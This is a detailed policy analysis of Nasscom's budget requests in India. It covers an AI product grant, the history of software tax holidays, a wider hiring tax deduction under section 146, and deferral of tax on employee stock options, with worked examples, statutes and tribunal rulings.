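Nasscom's claim that the country gains more than the firm is hard to test. Part of the country's gain is tax. The ₹10 crore product makes a profit of ₹8 crore over its life, or ₹12 crore with the ₹4 crore grant. If the grant is taxable and the firm would not have built the product without it, company tax of about 25% returns ₹3 crore to the government. If the firm would have built the product anyway, the grant brings in only ₹1 crore of extra tax. With equal numbers of both kinds of firm, the government recovers half of what it spends on grants.

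The rest of the case depends on benefits that spread to other companies. Engineers who learn to build an AI agent may leave and start their own firms, and competitors may copy the idea. The original firm can't charge for either, so it will tend to invest less than would be best for the country.

The American evidence on benefits to others is unclear. In a 2014 paper, Howell found no effect on how often later patents cited the winners' patents, and took this as a sign that such benefits were limited. The later NBER summary reports a strong rise in citation-weighted patenting, but that measure can rise just because winners file more patents. Patents are also a poor guide to an Indian services firm that may never apply for one. The case for benefits to others is stronger for retraining, because workers take their skills to their next employer. A firm can keep its software private, and if its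 customers are American insurers, many of the savings from using it go to the United States.

The claim about lost jobs and market share is the weakest of the four if the scheme is modest in size. NITI Aayog warns that India could lose jobs if it delays, and that other countries could take the lead in AI-driven services. But a ₹400 crore programme that produced 50 additional products would add ₹150 crore (about $17 million) a year to an industry with revenue of $315 billion. The government would have to spend about ₹76,000 crore, more than seven times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, to raise the industry's revenue by 1% this way.

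Firms are also building AI products without the scheme. HCLTech's AI revenue is growing fast, and about a quarter of technology services companies regularly used AI by June. Before Nasscom's request, the American investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners projected that Indian IT services would grow 8.7% a year to reach $400 billion by 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The forecast didn't rely on a new subsidy, but it looks optimistic beside the large exporters' recent results, and venture investors have reason to be hopeful about their own market.

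Nasscom can fairly reply that the other three quarters of companies have not got that far, and that industry totals do not show the small firms in trouble. But India loses less than these firms do if TCS or a mid-sized Indian rival takes over their clients. The country loses more if the work goes to a foreign AI company, or if the client no longer needs a supplier.

Even a grant that works uses money that could be spent on something else. At $14,500 per tester, as in the earlier retraining example, ₹400 crore would cover the full cost of retraining about 3,000 people. Retraining also fits the aims of Nasscom's scheme, so the ministries have to choose between funding products and retraining people before they compare the scheme with schools, roads or lower taxes.

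### The software tax holidays

India has subsidised this industry before, on a much larger scale, through the tax system. Until March 2011, exporters registered with the government's Software Technology Parks paid little or no income tax on their export profits. By then, the government had created special economic zones with a similar benefit. A company with a unit in a zone could deduct all of the unit's export profit for five years, half of it for the next five, and up to half for another five if it put the money into a reserve for reinvestment. The deduction closed to new units in 2020, but units that opened shortly before then can claim it into the 2030s.

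At a tax rate of 30%, a zone unit with a steady export profit of ₹100 crore a year saves ₹150 crore in the first five years and up to ₹300 crore over fifteen, before any minimum tax. A unit with a profit of ₹1 crore a year saves at most ₹3 crore over the same fifteen years, and one that loses money while it develops a product saves nothing. The tax holidays therefore gave the most to exporters that were already the most profitable, which is almost the opposite of what the American and Italian results would support.

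It is hard to say what the country got in return. The industry grew enormously during the tax holidays, but it also had cheap English-speaking engineers, better telecommunications and a rush of foreign work to fix the year 2000 computer bug. Nearly every serious exporter could claim the benefit, so there was no similar group without it to compare them with.

The industry kept growing after 2011, by 6% to 7% a year between 2015 and 2020, which suggests that Indian exporters could survive normal taxation. The evidence is limited, though, because the large firms had put much of their new work in the zones, where they still had a tax holiday.

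The total cost is also uncertain, because the government's estimates of forgone tax assume that companies would have earned the same profits without the relief. If some of the business existed only because of the tax holiday, the true cost was lower than estimated. To limit the zone benefit to new business, the law denied it to units that a company formed by splitting up an existing business. But an exporter could comply by placing its next contract in a zone and letting an older office shrink, and officials could not easily prove that the contract would otherwise have gone outside the zone.

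In its requests for Budget 2025-26, reported by Outlook Business, Nasscom also asked the government to let companies spend the zone reserves they still hold under this system on cloud computing, software, leased computers, and the salaries and training of new employees. This would need no selection committee and would release money that companies had already set aside. But only companies with past export profits in the zones have such reserves, so it would not help a small firm that never had a unit there.

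## The tax deduction for new jobs

Nasscom proposes widening an existing tax break for hiring. Under section 146 of the Income-tax Act, 2025, a company that adds staff can deduct an extra 30% of the new workers' pay from its taxable profit for three years. The deduction covers only workers who earn up to ₹25,000 a month, and Nasscom wants to raise that limit to ₹1 lakh.

Companies already deduct wages from taxable income as an ordinary cost, and this deduction is additional. A firm that pays a qualifying worker ₹3 lakh in a year deducts the ₹3 lakh plus another ₹90,000.

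The rule was previously section 80JJAA of the Income-tax Act, 1961. The Income Tax Department's *Section 80JJAA* (2025) gives the same percentage, period and ceiling for that section. It covered only factory workers until 2016, when Parliament rewrote it to include other industries and set the ₹25,000 limit. The 2025 Act kept that limit, which is consistent with the description of the Act in PRS Legislative Research's *Select Committee Report Summary* as mainly a simplification of the language.

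### Who counts as an additional employee

The text of section 146, which appears in ICAI's *Deduction in respect of additional employee cost*, sets conditions for both the employer and the worker. The employer must:

- have business profits and be subject to a compulsory tax audit under section 63
- file an accountant's report on the claim by the due date
- employ more people in total than on the last day of the previous tax year
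- pay the workers through a bank or another approved electronic method
- not have formed the business by splitting up or reconstructing an existing one, or acquired it from someone else (there is an exception for reviving certain businesses).

The worker must:

- earn no more than ₹25,000 a month in total
- work for the employer for at least 240 days in the tax year, or 150 days if the firm makes clothing, footwear or leather goods
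- belong to a recognised provident fund, the retirement savings scheme for formal employees
- not be someone whose entire pension scheme contribution the government pays.

Pay doesn't include the employer's compulsory provident fund contributions or lump sums paid at the end of a job. A package of ₹26,800 a month that includes ₹1,800 of these contributions therefore meets the ceiling exactly.

The audit condition could exclude many of Nasscom's smallest members. Section 63 generally requires an audit once a business's turnover passes ₹1 crore, or ₹10 crore if it handles almost no cash. A software firm with sales of ₹6 crore, all paid by bank transfer, therefore seems not to qualify for the deduction, whatever it pays its staff.

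The 240-day rule is awkward for IT firms because many campus recruits start between September and December. In a non-leap year, a worker has to start by 4 August to reach 240 days before the tax year ends on 31 March. Someone who starts later counts in the following year if they work 240 days then. But the section also allows no deduction in a year when headcount doesn't rise. If a firm hires 1,000 graduates in October 2027 and then stops growing, a tax officer could argue that those graduates never qualify.

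The rule on acquired businesses matters when work moves between companies. For example, TCS's takeover of Best Buy's Indian centre adds people to TCS's payroll but creates no jobs, and the section appears to deny relief for that business.

### The programme Nasscom wants to match

Nasscom wants the deduction's wage ceiling to match the ₹1 lakh limit of the Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana, the government's main programme of cash payments for new jobs. According to Business Standard, Nasscom says this would make more formal jobs eligible, including entry-level ones in technology services.

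The Rozgar Yojana covers jobs that start between 1 August 2025 and 31 July 2027. It has a budget of ₹99,446 crore and is meant to support more than 3.5 crore jobs, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *‘PM Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana (PM-VBRY)’ to come into effect* (2025). First-time employees receive up to ₹15,000 in two instalments. They get the second only after working for a year and completing a course in personal finance.

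Employers receive a monthly amount for each additional worker, for two years in most industries and four in manufacturing. The amount depends on the wage on which the firm makes provident fund contributions:

| Provident fund wage, ₹ a month | Payment to the employer, ₹ a month |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 10% of the wage, up to 1,000 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Above 20,000, for workers with total pay of up to ₹1 lakh | 3,000 |

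The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana Guidelines* (2025) also require a net increase in staff. A firm with fewer than 50 employees must add at least two people, and a larger one at least five. The government compares the firm's headcount with its average from August 2024 to July 2025 and pays every six months. (The guidelines are inconsistent about a worker on exactly ₹1 lakh, whom one clause includes and another leaves out.)

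The government pays cash support whether or not the firm makes a profit, and the firm counts it as taxable income. But the value of a deduction depends on how much tax the firm would otherwise owe.

The usual tax rate for large companies is now 25.17%, including surcharges. Companies that choose this rate give up most deductions but keep the one for new jobs. The rate applied to about 61% of companies' taxable income in FY24, based on figures in the Government of India's *Receipt Budget, 2026-2027*.

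At that rate, hiring a worker on ₹25,000 a month saves the employer about ₹22,650 in tax a year (₹3 lakh × 30% × 25.17%). Hiring one on ₹1 lakh a month would save about ₹90,600. The table compares these savings with the Rozgar Yojana's ₹36,000 a year, which is worth about ₹26,900 after tax. It assumes that the worker stays for the full year and, for the two higher salaries, that Nasscom gets its new ceiling.

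| Monthly pay | Yearly pay | Tax saved under section 146 | Share of pay | Rozgar Yojana cash after tax | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹25,000 | ₹3 lakh | ₹22,650 | 7.6% | ₹26,900 | 9.0% |
| ₹50,000 | ₹6 lakh | ₹45,300 | 7.6% | ₹26,900 | 4.5% |
| ₹1 lakh | ₹12 lakh | ₹90,600 | 7.6% | ₹26,900 | 2.2% |

Nasscom's proposal would copy the Rozgar Yojana's wage limit but not its limit on payments. The Rozgar Yojana gives an employer the same cash for a worker on ₹1 lakh as for one on ₹25,000, so the payment covers a larger share of the lower-paid worker's wage. The wider deduction would be worth four times as much to the employer for the better-paid worker.

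An employer can apparently claim both the tax deduction and the cash incentive, since the guidelines allow the cash on top of other incentives. For a worker on ₹25,000, together they cover about 16.5% of pay in each of the first two years.

The dates also weaken the case for matching the two limits. Nasscom wants section 146, which has no end date, to follow a limit that the government chose for a two-year hiring programme. If the Budget raised the ceiling with effect from 1 April 2027, the Rozgar Yojana would accept new hires for only four more months.

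A better argument for some increase is that wages have risen since 2016. According to Outlook Business, Nasscom made this argument before Budget 2026-27, when it asked for the same ₹1 lakh ceiling and said the current one was far below typical entry-level pay in the industry. If the ceiling had risen by 5% a year for ten years, it would now be about ₹41,000. Reaching ₹1 lakh would have taken about 15% a year.

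Large Indian IT firms have long started most of their campus recruits at roughly ₹3 lakh to ₹4 lakh a year, or ₹25,000 to ₹33,000 a month, so a ceiling of ₹41,000 a month would cover them. The specialist graduates whom HCLTech hires for up to ₹18 lakh a year would earn too much even for Nasscom's ceiling of ₹1 lakh a month, or ₹12 lakh a year. The higher ceiling would mainly matter for jobs that pay between these two levels, many of which go to people with several years' experience.

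### Firms that replace staff, lose money or pay slightly more

A firm that hires 5,000 graduates while 6,000 employees leave gets no deduction under section 146, because its headcount has fallen by 1,000. This is true however little it pays the graduates, so raising the pay ceiling wouldn't help such a firm.

If only 4,000 people leave, headcount rises by 1,000. The law counts a worker "whose employment increases the total number of employees", which most naturally limits the claim to 1,000 of the 5,000 graduates. The section doesn't explain how to choose the 1,000, and a firm might argue that all 5,000 count once the total has risen. At ₹30,000 a month and under the wider ceiling, the firm would save about ₹2.7 crore a year in tax on the first reading and ₹13.6 crore on the second. If Parliament raises the ceiling, it should also settle which reading applies, because the amounts in dispute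 will grow.

Because the deduction requires a net increase in employees, Nasscom's largest members would gain little while they grow slowly. Infosys added 551 people in the year to September. If it added as many over a tax year and paid each ₹1 lakh a month, it would save about ₹5 crore a year in tax for those employees. Its profit in the September quarter alone was ₹7,823 crore. Firms that are still adding people, such as many GCCs and the faster-growing mid-sized exporters, would gain the most.

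The deduction also gives no benefit to a company that retrains its testers for new roles, because retraining them doesn't add to headcount. In this respect it works against the AI scheme.

Section 146 is more lenient than the Rozgar Yojana towards a firm that cuts jobs and then rehires. Suppose a company cuts its workforce from 100,000 to 94,000 in one year and raises it to 99,000 the next. Under Section 146, it gets no deduction in the first year, but it can count up to 5,000 additional employees in the second because the baseline resets every 31 March, even though it still employs fewer people than at the start. The Rozgar Yojana uses a fixed baseline, so if the company's average in 2024-25 was 100,000, it would receive nothing in either year.

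A start-up without profits can't use the deduction, and section 146 has no provision for carrying it forward. If the start-up hires ten people in FY28 and first makes a taxable profit in FY30, it can use only the third year's relief. According to the Government of India, 45% of companies that filed returns for FY24 reported losses and nearly 5% reported zero profit.

The Rozgar Yojana usually suits such a firm better. An established start-up with 30 employees that adds ten people earning ₹60,000 a month each could receive ₹3.6 lakh a year. A start-up that registered with the provident fund after the programme began has an assumed baseline of 20 employees, so it gets nothing until it has at least 22.

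The pay ceiling also creates a problem because an employer gets no tax relief for a worker paid just above it. If an employer raises a worker's pay from ₹25,000 to ₹25,500 a month, it pays another ₹6,000 a year and loses a tax saving of ₹22,650. With a ceiling of ₹1 lakh, a rise of even one rupee could cost the employer ₹90,600. Firms therefore have a reason to hold salaries just under the limit or to move part of the pay outside the legal definition. The Rozgar Yojana avoids some of this by checking total pay when the worker joins, so a later rise doesn't end the payments.

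Parliament could remove the sudden loss by capping the pay that counts instead of excluding better-paid workers. If the deduction covered the first ₹25,000 of any new employee's monthly pay, an employer would save ₹22,650 a year on a worker earning ₹25,000 a month and the same on one earning ₹1 lakh. Technology jobs would then qualify, as Nasscom says it wants, and the deduction for a worker on ₹1 lakh would cost the government a quarter as much as if all their pay counted.

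### Whether hiring subsidies create jobs

A company that planned to add 100 people anyway can claim the deduction for all of them. If the deduction leads it to add 105, the government gives tax relief on all 105 jobs, though only five are extra. At ₹25,000 a month, three years of relief comes to about ₹68,000 a worker, so each extra job costs the government ₹14.3 lakh. At ₹1 lakh a month, each would cost ₹57 lakh. If the company adds 125 people instead, the cost of each extra job falls to ₹3.4 lakh at the lower salary and ₹13.6 lakh at the higher one.

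Studies from France and the United States suggest when such subsidies work. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019) examined a credit that France introduced during the 2008-09 recession for very small firms that hired low-wage workers. The credit raised employment without raising wages. But the researchers attributed much of its success to the fact that it was unexpected, was temporary and covered jobs whose wages couldn't easily adjust. They estimated that a permanent credit for jobs with flexible wages would cost far more per job created.

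The deduction under Section 146 is permanent, so firms can plan for it. Raising the ceiling to ₹1 lakh would also extend it to workers who negotiate their pay and could take part of the subsidy as a higher salary. The French results therefore support the present deduction only weakly, and they support Nasscom's extension even less.

In *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits* (2017), Neumark and Grijalva found that hiring credits in American states had mixed results. Some designs worked better, including credits that a state could take back if the employer missed its job targets. Some credits raised hiring much more than employment, which suggests that firms were replacing workers. India's deduction guards against this within a single year by requiring a net increase in headcount, but section 146 has no express rule for recovering the relief if the firm later shrinks.

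There is little evidence on the Indian deduction itself. The Government of India's *Statement of Revenue Impact of Tax Incentives under the Central Tax System* says that some subsidised activity might have been smaller or might not have happened without the incentives, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs, if any, the deduction created.

The Rozgar Yojana's totals can't settle the question either. By February 2026 it had enrolled 55.9 lakh first-time employees and 1.14 crore people returning to the workforce, according to New India Samachar. The second figure can include people who only changed jobs, such as an engineer who moved from Wipro to Infosys, because the guidelines count anyone with an earlier provident fund membership who joins a new employer as a returning worker.

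Enrolment doesn't guarantee payment. The programme pays employers only for net new jobs, according to *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana* from EPFO, the provident fund organisation that runs it. PMINDIA's *PM to disburse incentives worth around ₹2,400 crore* (2026), a notice from the prime minister's office, put the number of beneficiaries at 15 lakh in June. That figure counts supported jobs, many of which firms might have created anyway. The programme's rules call for an outside evaluation after the first year. Comparing firms just above and just below the minimum number of extra workers could help show whether employers hire more to qualify.

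### What the wider deduction would cost

The government estimates that the existing deduction reduced companies' taxes by ₹3,448 crore in FY23 and ₹4,156 crore in FY24, and projects a reduction of ₹4,696 crore for FY25. It reduced taxes for partnerships and individuals by only about ₹92 crore in FY24.

These estimates are probably too high because the government values every company's deduction at a tax rate of 34.77%. If all the companies paid 25.17%, the FY24 cost would be about ₹3,000 crore. The true figure should lie between that and the government's estimate. Like the estimates for the software tax holidays, these estimates also leave out any business that exists only because of the tax relief.

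The FY24 figure implies that companies claimed relief on about ₹39,800 crore of pay. Since no qualifying worker can earn more than ₹3 lakh a year, the claims must have covered the equivalent of at least 13 lakh full-year workers, hired over three years. The deduction is already widely used, even if Nasscom is right that it misses most technology jobs.

There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of Nasscom's change. For every additional one lakh eligible workers earning an average of ₹50,000 a month, the government would give up about ₹453 crore a year, or ₹1,360 crore over three years. The IT industry added about 1.35 lakh people in FY26, but the higher ceiling would also apply to banks, hospitals, retailers and any other business that meets the conditions. If 2.2 lakh more workers at that average salary became eligible each year, the deduction's cost would roughly double by the third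 year, measured at the 25.17% tax rate.

Nasscom's claim that its previous Budget proposals would be revenue neutral "over time" is therefore hard to accept for this deduction. A higher ceiling reduces tax revenue as soon as firms claim the deduction, so the government would have to recover the money from jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Suppose again that a company adds 125 workers at ₹1 lakh a month each, and would have added only 100 without the deduction. The tax relief costs about ₹3.4 crore over three years. In the earlier billing example, profit was a third of cost, so a worker who costs ₹12 lakh a year would bring in about ₹4 lakh of profit and ₹1 lakh of company tax. The 25 extra workers would have to stay in their jobs for more than 13 years to repay the relief. If all 125 jobs were extra, repaying it would take less than three years.

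The workers' income tax would add little revenue. Under India's default personal tax rules, someone whose only income is a salary of up to ₹12 lakh pays none, and Nasscom's proposed salary ceiling is the same. The workers' spending would bring in some sales tax, but probably not enough to cover the cost of the change unless the deduction caused a large share of the hiring.

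## Taxing employee shares before they can be sold

Start-ups without profits can't use the hiring deduction, so Nasscom's request on employee shares matters more to them. Their employees can owe income tax on shares years before anyone offers to buy them. Nasscom wants the government to postpone this tax, reduce it if the shares lose value, and explicitly allow employers to deduct the cost.

### From grant to sale

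A company grants an employee an option to buy a fixed number of shares at a fixed price. The option vests when the employee has earned the right to use it, usually by staying for a set number of years. The employee exercises it by paying the price, and the company then allots the shares. Selling the shares is the last step, and at an unlisted company it may never happen.

With an RSU there is nothing to exercise, and the company allots the shares once the employee has met the conditions.

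India taxes employee stock options when the company allots the shares, not when the options are granted or vest. According to the Income Tax Department's *Perquisite* (2025), section 17 of the 2025 Act counts shares as part of salary if an employer provides them free or at a reduced price. The taxable benefit is the shares' market value on the day the employee exercises the option, minus what the employee paid. For unlisted shares, draft rules on the tax website TaxGuru would require a merchant banker to determine that value.

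Section 392, set out in the Income Tax Department's *Salary and accumulated balance due to an employee* (2026), requires the employer to withhold the tax just as it does for cash salary. Allotting shares produces no cash to withhold, so the money normally comes out of the employee's pay. The employer can pay the tax itself, but that uses up the cash it was trying to save.

When the employee sells, any further growth in the shares' value is a capital gain. Under section 73, the cost of the shares is the market value already used for the salary tax (Income Tax Department, *Cost with reference to certain modes of acquisition*, 2026). Gains on unlisted shares held for more than 24 months are taxed at 12.5% plus any surcharge (Inc42, *Will Budget 2025 Finally Bring Startup ESOP Tax Relief?*). The usual 4% cess brings the rate to 13% before any surcharge.

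Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of HCL, calls this "dual taxation" in Outlook Business' *Explained* and argues that it pushes start-ups offshore. But the two taxes apply to different parts of the gain. The main problem is that employees owe the salary tax before they can sell the shares, and the amount isn't reduced if the share price later falls.

### One employee and 1,000 shares

Suppose an employee buys 1,000 shares at ₹100 each when a merchant banker values them at ₹1,100 each. The employee pays ₹1 lakh for shares worth ₹11 lakh, so ₹10 lakh counts as salary. The tax is ₹3.12 lakh at 31.2%, which is the top 30% rate plus cess. The employee has now spent ₹4.12 lakh and received no cash.

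Under Nasscom's proposal, the employee would pay nothing at this point. If a sale came first, the employee would owe tax on ₹10 lakh or the actual gain, whichever was lower. The table assumes that the employee sells after more than two years, while the company is still unlisted, and that growth above ₹1,100 remains a capital gain.

| Outcome | Gain before tax | Total tax now | Total tax under the request | Result after tax now | Result after tax under the request |
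|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at ₹2,000 | ₹19 lakh | ₹4.29 lakh | ₹4.29 lakh | ₹14.71 lakh | ₹14.71 lakh |
| Sale at ₹400 | ₹3 lakh | ₹3.12 lakh | ₹93,600 | Loss of ₹12,000 | ₹2.06 lakh |
| Company fails | Loss of ₹1 lakh | ₹3.12 lakh | None | Loss of ₹4.12 lakh | Loss of ₹1 lakh |

The sale at ₹400 supports Nasscom's case, because the present tax is larger than the employee's entire gain. The employee also has a capital loss of ₹7 lakh, but can set it only against other capital gains, which many employees don't have.

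Parliament would also need to change section 73. If it taxed only ₹3 lakh as salary but left the cost of each share at ₹1,100, the employee would keep the ₹7 lakh capital loss and could use it to cut the tax on other investments. The cost should be the price paid plus the amount taxed as salary, which comes to ₹400 a share.

The present rule can be harsher on people with lower salaries. Someone earning ₹12 lakh a year, who otherwise owes no income tax, would owe about ₹2.4 lakh, more than two months' pay, on a share benefit of ₹10 lakh.

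An option holder can often avoid the problem by waiting to exercise until there is a buyer. An employee who exercised and sold on the same day at ₹2,000 would pay salary tax on the full ₹19 lakh, about ₹5.93 lakh. That is ₹1.64 lakh more than in the table, but the employee would not have risked paying tax on shares that later became worthless.

RSU holders can't wait in this way. If the 1,000 shares came free through an RSU, the taxable benefit would be ₹11 lakh and the tax ₹3.43 lakh. People who leave a company may also have to exercise their options within a few months or lose them.

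Some companies pay staff for vested options that they haven't exercised. The Income-tax Appellate Tribunal treated such a payment as capital gains in a ruling covered by Free Press Journal's *Big Tax Relief For Startup Employees On ESOP Buybacks*. Courts disagree on whether these payments are salary, according to Business Standard's *ESOP tax treatment uncertain as courts differ on pre-exercise payouts* (2026). Nasscom's reported proposal covers tax after options are exercised, so it wouldn't settle that dispute.

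### The deferral that certified start-ups already have

Since 2020, employees of some start-ups have been able to postpone the salary tax. The employer must meet the definition in section 140, in the Income Tax Department's *Special provision in respect of specified business* (2026). It must be a company or limited liability partnership that:

- began between 1 April 2016 and 31 March 2030
- has turnover of no more than ₹300 crore
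- works on innovation, or has a scalable business with high potential to create jobs or wealth
- holds a certificate from the Inter-Ministerial Board.

The turnover limit was ₹100 crore until April 2026. The increase follows a new official definition of a start-up, which allows turnover of up to ₹200 crore for ordinary start-ups and ₹300 crore for deep-technology ones, according to the accountancy website CAalley.

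Section 289, in the Income Tax Department's *Notice of demand* (2025), makes the deferred tax due within 14 days of the earliest of three dates: 60 months after the end of the tax year in which the shares are allotted, the sale of the shares, or the employee's departure. For shares allotted in June 2027, the 60 months run from March 2028 to March 2033. The old Act gave 48 months from the end of the assessment year, which is the year after the income arises, so the limit hasn't changed.

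This rule postpones the tax without reducing it. If the shares in the example sell for ₹400, the employee still owes ₹3.12 lakh out of proceeds of ₹4 lakh. If the start-up fails and dismisses its staff, the employee must pay ₹3.12 lakh in tax on worthless shares within 14 days of losing the job.

Few companies qualify, mainly because of the certificate. In January 2026, fewer than 4,000 start-ups held one, about 2.5% of the 1.59 lakh that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) recognised, according to Gupta in *Union budget 2026*. The share was the same a year earlier, when 3,605 of roughly 1.43 lakh held one.

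The certificate exists mainly for a different tax break, which exempts a start-up's profits for three of its first ten years. A start-up that expects losses has little reason to apply for that exemption. Applicants must also satisfy the board, which approved 187 start-ups at its April 2025 meeting, according to Outlook Business' *Over 180 Start-Ups Will Get 100% Income Tax Exemption*.

The 2.5% figure probably overstates how many employees miss out, since many small start-ups don't give staff shares at all. The number of certified companies also doesn't show how many employees have used the deferral.

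### How the request goes further

Business Standard gives the main terms of Nasscom's request. They differ from the present deferral in several ways:

| Clause | Present deferral | Nasscom's request |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Certified start-up | Unlisted company |
| Amount taxed as salary | Benefit at exercise | Lower of the benefit at exercise and the gain realised |
| Time limit | 60 months after the end of the tax year | Ten years after exercise |
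| Sale | Ends the deferral | Ends the deferral |
| Listing | No effect | Ends the deferral |
| Leaving the employer | Ends the deferral | Not among the three events |
| Cap per employee | None | Yes, amount not reported |
| Safeguards | Certificate and limits on age and turnover | Yes, details not reported |

Nasscom's request is stricter than the present rule when a start-up lists. If a certified start-up lists after two years, its employees can currently keep deferring the tax, but under Nasscom's proposal they would have to pay it at the listing.

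The request doesn't appear to help most GCC staff who receive shares. Their employer may be an unlisted Indian company, but the shares are usually in its listed foreign parent, so staff can sell them.

Nasscom has asked for more over time. In December 2022, when only 635 start-ups held the certificate, Nasscom (2022) wanted the deferral to cover more start-ups without each having to seek permission. Before Budget 2025-26, it asked for all DPIIT-recognised start-ups to qualify. Its policy head, Ashish Aggarwal, argued that employees would still pay the full tax, but later, according to Outlook Business. After that Budget, Nasscom also called for moving the tax to when employees sell their shares.

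For Budget 2026-27, Nasscom repeated its request on DPIIT-recognised start-ups. It said wider deferral would help them compete with larger businesses for talent, according to KNN India's *Nasscom Flags Tax Pain Points Ahead of Union Budget 2026* (2026). The accountancy firm EY noted that the Budget did not address the wider start-up sector's demand that employee shares be taxed when they are sold.

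Aggarwal's argument from 2025 no longer fits the request. Under the lower-of rule, an employee whose shares fall in value would never pay the full tax, so the government would permanently lose some revenue. Extending the existing deferral to all recognised start-ups would be a smaller change and cost the government less.

### Resignations, lock-ins and moves abroad

If the employee in the example works for a certified start-up and resigns in year three, the whole ₹3.12 lakh is due within two weeks, even if the shares still can't be sold. Founders call this the "resignation trigger", according to The Mainstream. It can keep people in jobs they want to leave.

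Someone who resigns and then exercises a share option seems to get no tax deferral at all. Section 17 taxes shares from a former employer, but section 289 defers the tax only on shares from the current one.

Under Nasscom's three events, leaving the company would not trigger the tax. That would be fairer to employees but would make the tax harder to collect. A company can withhold tax from its employees' salaries, but it pays no salary to someone who left five years ago. When a former employee sells shares, however, the company must register the new owner, so Parliament could bar it from doing so until it has received the tax.

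Employees can't always sell their shares when their company lists. Indian market rules impose a six-month lock-in on most shares that investors held before a listing. The rules generally exempt shares that employees got through an option plan the company has fully disclosed, but the company or its bankers can still impose a lock-in by contract.

Suppose the shares list at ₹1,500 and employees can't sell for six months. At listing, the employee would owe ₹3.12 lakh in tax on the original ₹10 lakh benefit. If the price fell to ₹400 by the end of the lock-in, tax would take nearly all the proceeds, as it does now. Parliament could avoid this by making the tax due when the employee is first free to sell and basing it on that day's price.

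The ten-year limit has a similar weakness. If nobody has bought the shares by then, there is no realised gain to compare with the ₹10 lakh, so the employee would need another valuation. At a value of ₹1,100 or more, the employee would again owe ₹3.12 lakh in tax without having received any cash, although inflation of 5% a year would have cut the real cost to about ₹1.9 lakh.

Without a limit, however, an owner could keep a company private and leave the tax unpaid indefinitely. One solution would be to let employees pay with some of their shares, giving them either to the government or back to the company. If the company bought the shares back, it would need enough cash to pay the tax.

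The government could lose more money when employees move abroad. KPMG's *FMV on exercise date allowed as cost of acquisition of shares* (2026) describes a tribunal case about Rajesh Hemrajani, a UK resident who worked for the British branch of the Indian IT firm L&T Infotech. He bought 1,540 shares for ₹1 each when each was worth ₹1,753.58, and sold them for about ₹26 lakh, according to TaxGuru's *Rajesh R Hemrajani Vs ITO (ITAT Mumbai)*.

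India hadn't taxed the benefit at exercise, because Hemrajani wasn't resident there. The tax office wanted to use the ₹1 price as his cost, which would have made almost all the proceeds taxable. The tribunal accepted the market value at exercise as his cost, so he had a capital loss of ₹1,00,650.

That case concerned the old Act, but section 73 keeps the same approach. If an employee earned the shares in India and moved to London before selling, India would still have a claim to the deferred salary tax but might have to collect it abroad. Most of the sale proceeds would be free of capital gains tax, because the market value at exercise would count as the cost of the shares.

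As safeguards, Nasscom suggested in 2025 that companies offer eligible options only to taxpayers resident in India, and on the same terms to all employees. The residence condition wouldn't ensure that the tax was collected from an employee who moved abroad after receiving the shares. Depositing some of the shares with a trustee would, provided they were worth enough to cover the tax.

### The employer's deduction

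When a company sells an employee shares worth ₹11 lakh for ₹1 lakh, it spends no cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost because they own a slightly smaller part of the company. Companies and the tax department have argued for years over whether the ₹10 lakh discount is a business expense.

In the leading case, the drug company Biocon transferred shares at face value to a trust for staff who exercised their options. It claimed the discount as a deduction under section 37 of the 1961 Act, the general rule for business expenses. A special bench of the tribunal ruled for Biocon in 2013, and the Karnataka High Court upheld the ruling in 2020. The Delhi High Court quoted the Karnataka judgment at length in 2022.

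The Karnataka court reasoned that an expense need not involve cash and can include a loss, according to BharatTax's *XSEED EDUCATION PRIVATE LIMITED,BANGALORE vs. DEPUTY COMMISSIONER OF INCOME-TAX* and an April 2026 High Court order on Indian Kanoon (2026). On this view, the discount is a way of paying staff.

The tax department replies that money from issuing shares is a capital receipt, so receiving less of it can't be a business expense. It made this argument in an appeal reported on Tax Heal, a tax website, which also mentions a pending Supreme Court case about Lemon Tree Hotels. In a dispute with IBM, the department called the expense hypothetical. The tribunal still upheld IBM's ₹903 crore deduction, according to Taxscan.

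Companies have continued to win in the lower courts. In January 2026 the tribunal in Delhi allowed another deduction, holding that a pending Supreme Court petition doesn't cancel a High Court ruling, as ABCAUS's *Expenses incurred on ESOP are allowable as revenue expenditure u/s 37(1)* (2026) reports. An express deduction would therefore mainly spare companies years of litigation and protect their future claims if the Supreme Court sided with the department.

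Nasscom's formula is also simpler than the tribunal's because it would allow a single deduction at exercise. In the Biocon case, the discount was measured from the market value at grant, according to TaxGuru's *CIT Vs Biocon Ltd. (Karnataka High Court)*. The tribunal let Biocon deduct that amount over the vesting period and correct it at exercise.

In the example, a company taxed at 25.17% would save about ₹2.52 lakh by deducting the ₹10 lakh. The employee now pays ₹3.12 lakh in salary tax, so the government would still collect about ₹60,000 on balance. If Parliament granted both of Nasscom's requests and the shares later sold at ₹400, the government would give up ₹2.52 lakh at exercise and collect only ₹93,600 at the sale. To prevent this loss, it could allow the deduction only when the employee pays tax, and only for the amount taxed.

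### The case against deferral

If employees of unlisted companies received ₹1,000 crore of share benefits in a year, salary tax at 31.2% would come to ₹312 crore. Collecting it five years late would cost the government about ₹90 crore at 7% interest, even if everyone paid in full. If a quarter of the benefit came from shares that became worthless, the government would never collect ₹78 crore of the tax.

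Supporters can fairly reply that many employees now avoid exercising until they can sell, so the government already waits for its money. But deferral could also reduce the amount it collects. If these employees were encouraged to exercise early, more of their gain would be capital gain, taxed at 13% instead of 31.2%. In the example, that would cut the tax on a sale at ₹2,000 from ₹5.93 lakh to ₹4.29 lakh.

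Low valuations would increase the saving. If the merchant banker had valued the shares at ₹300 instead of ₹1,100, the total tax on the same sale would be about ₹2.83 lakh. Employers already have an incentive to seek low valuations, but more employees would benefit from them if they could exercise early without paying tax immediately.

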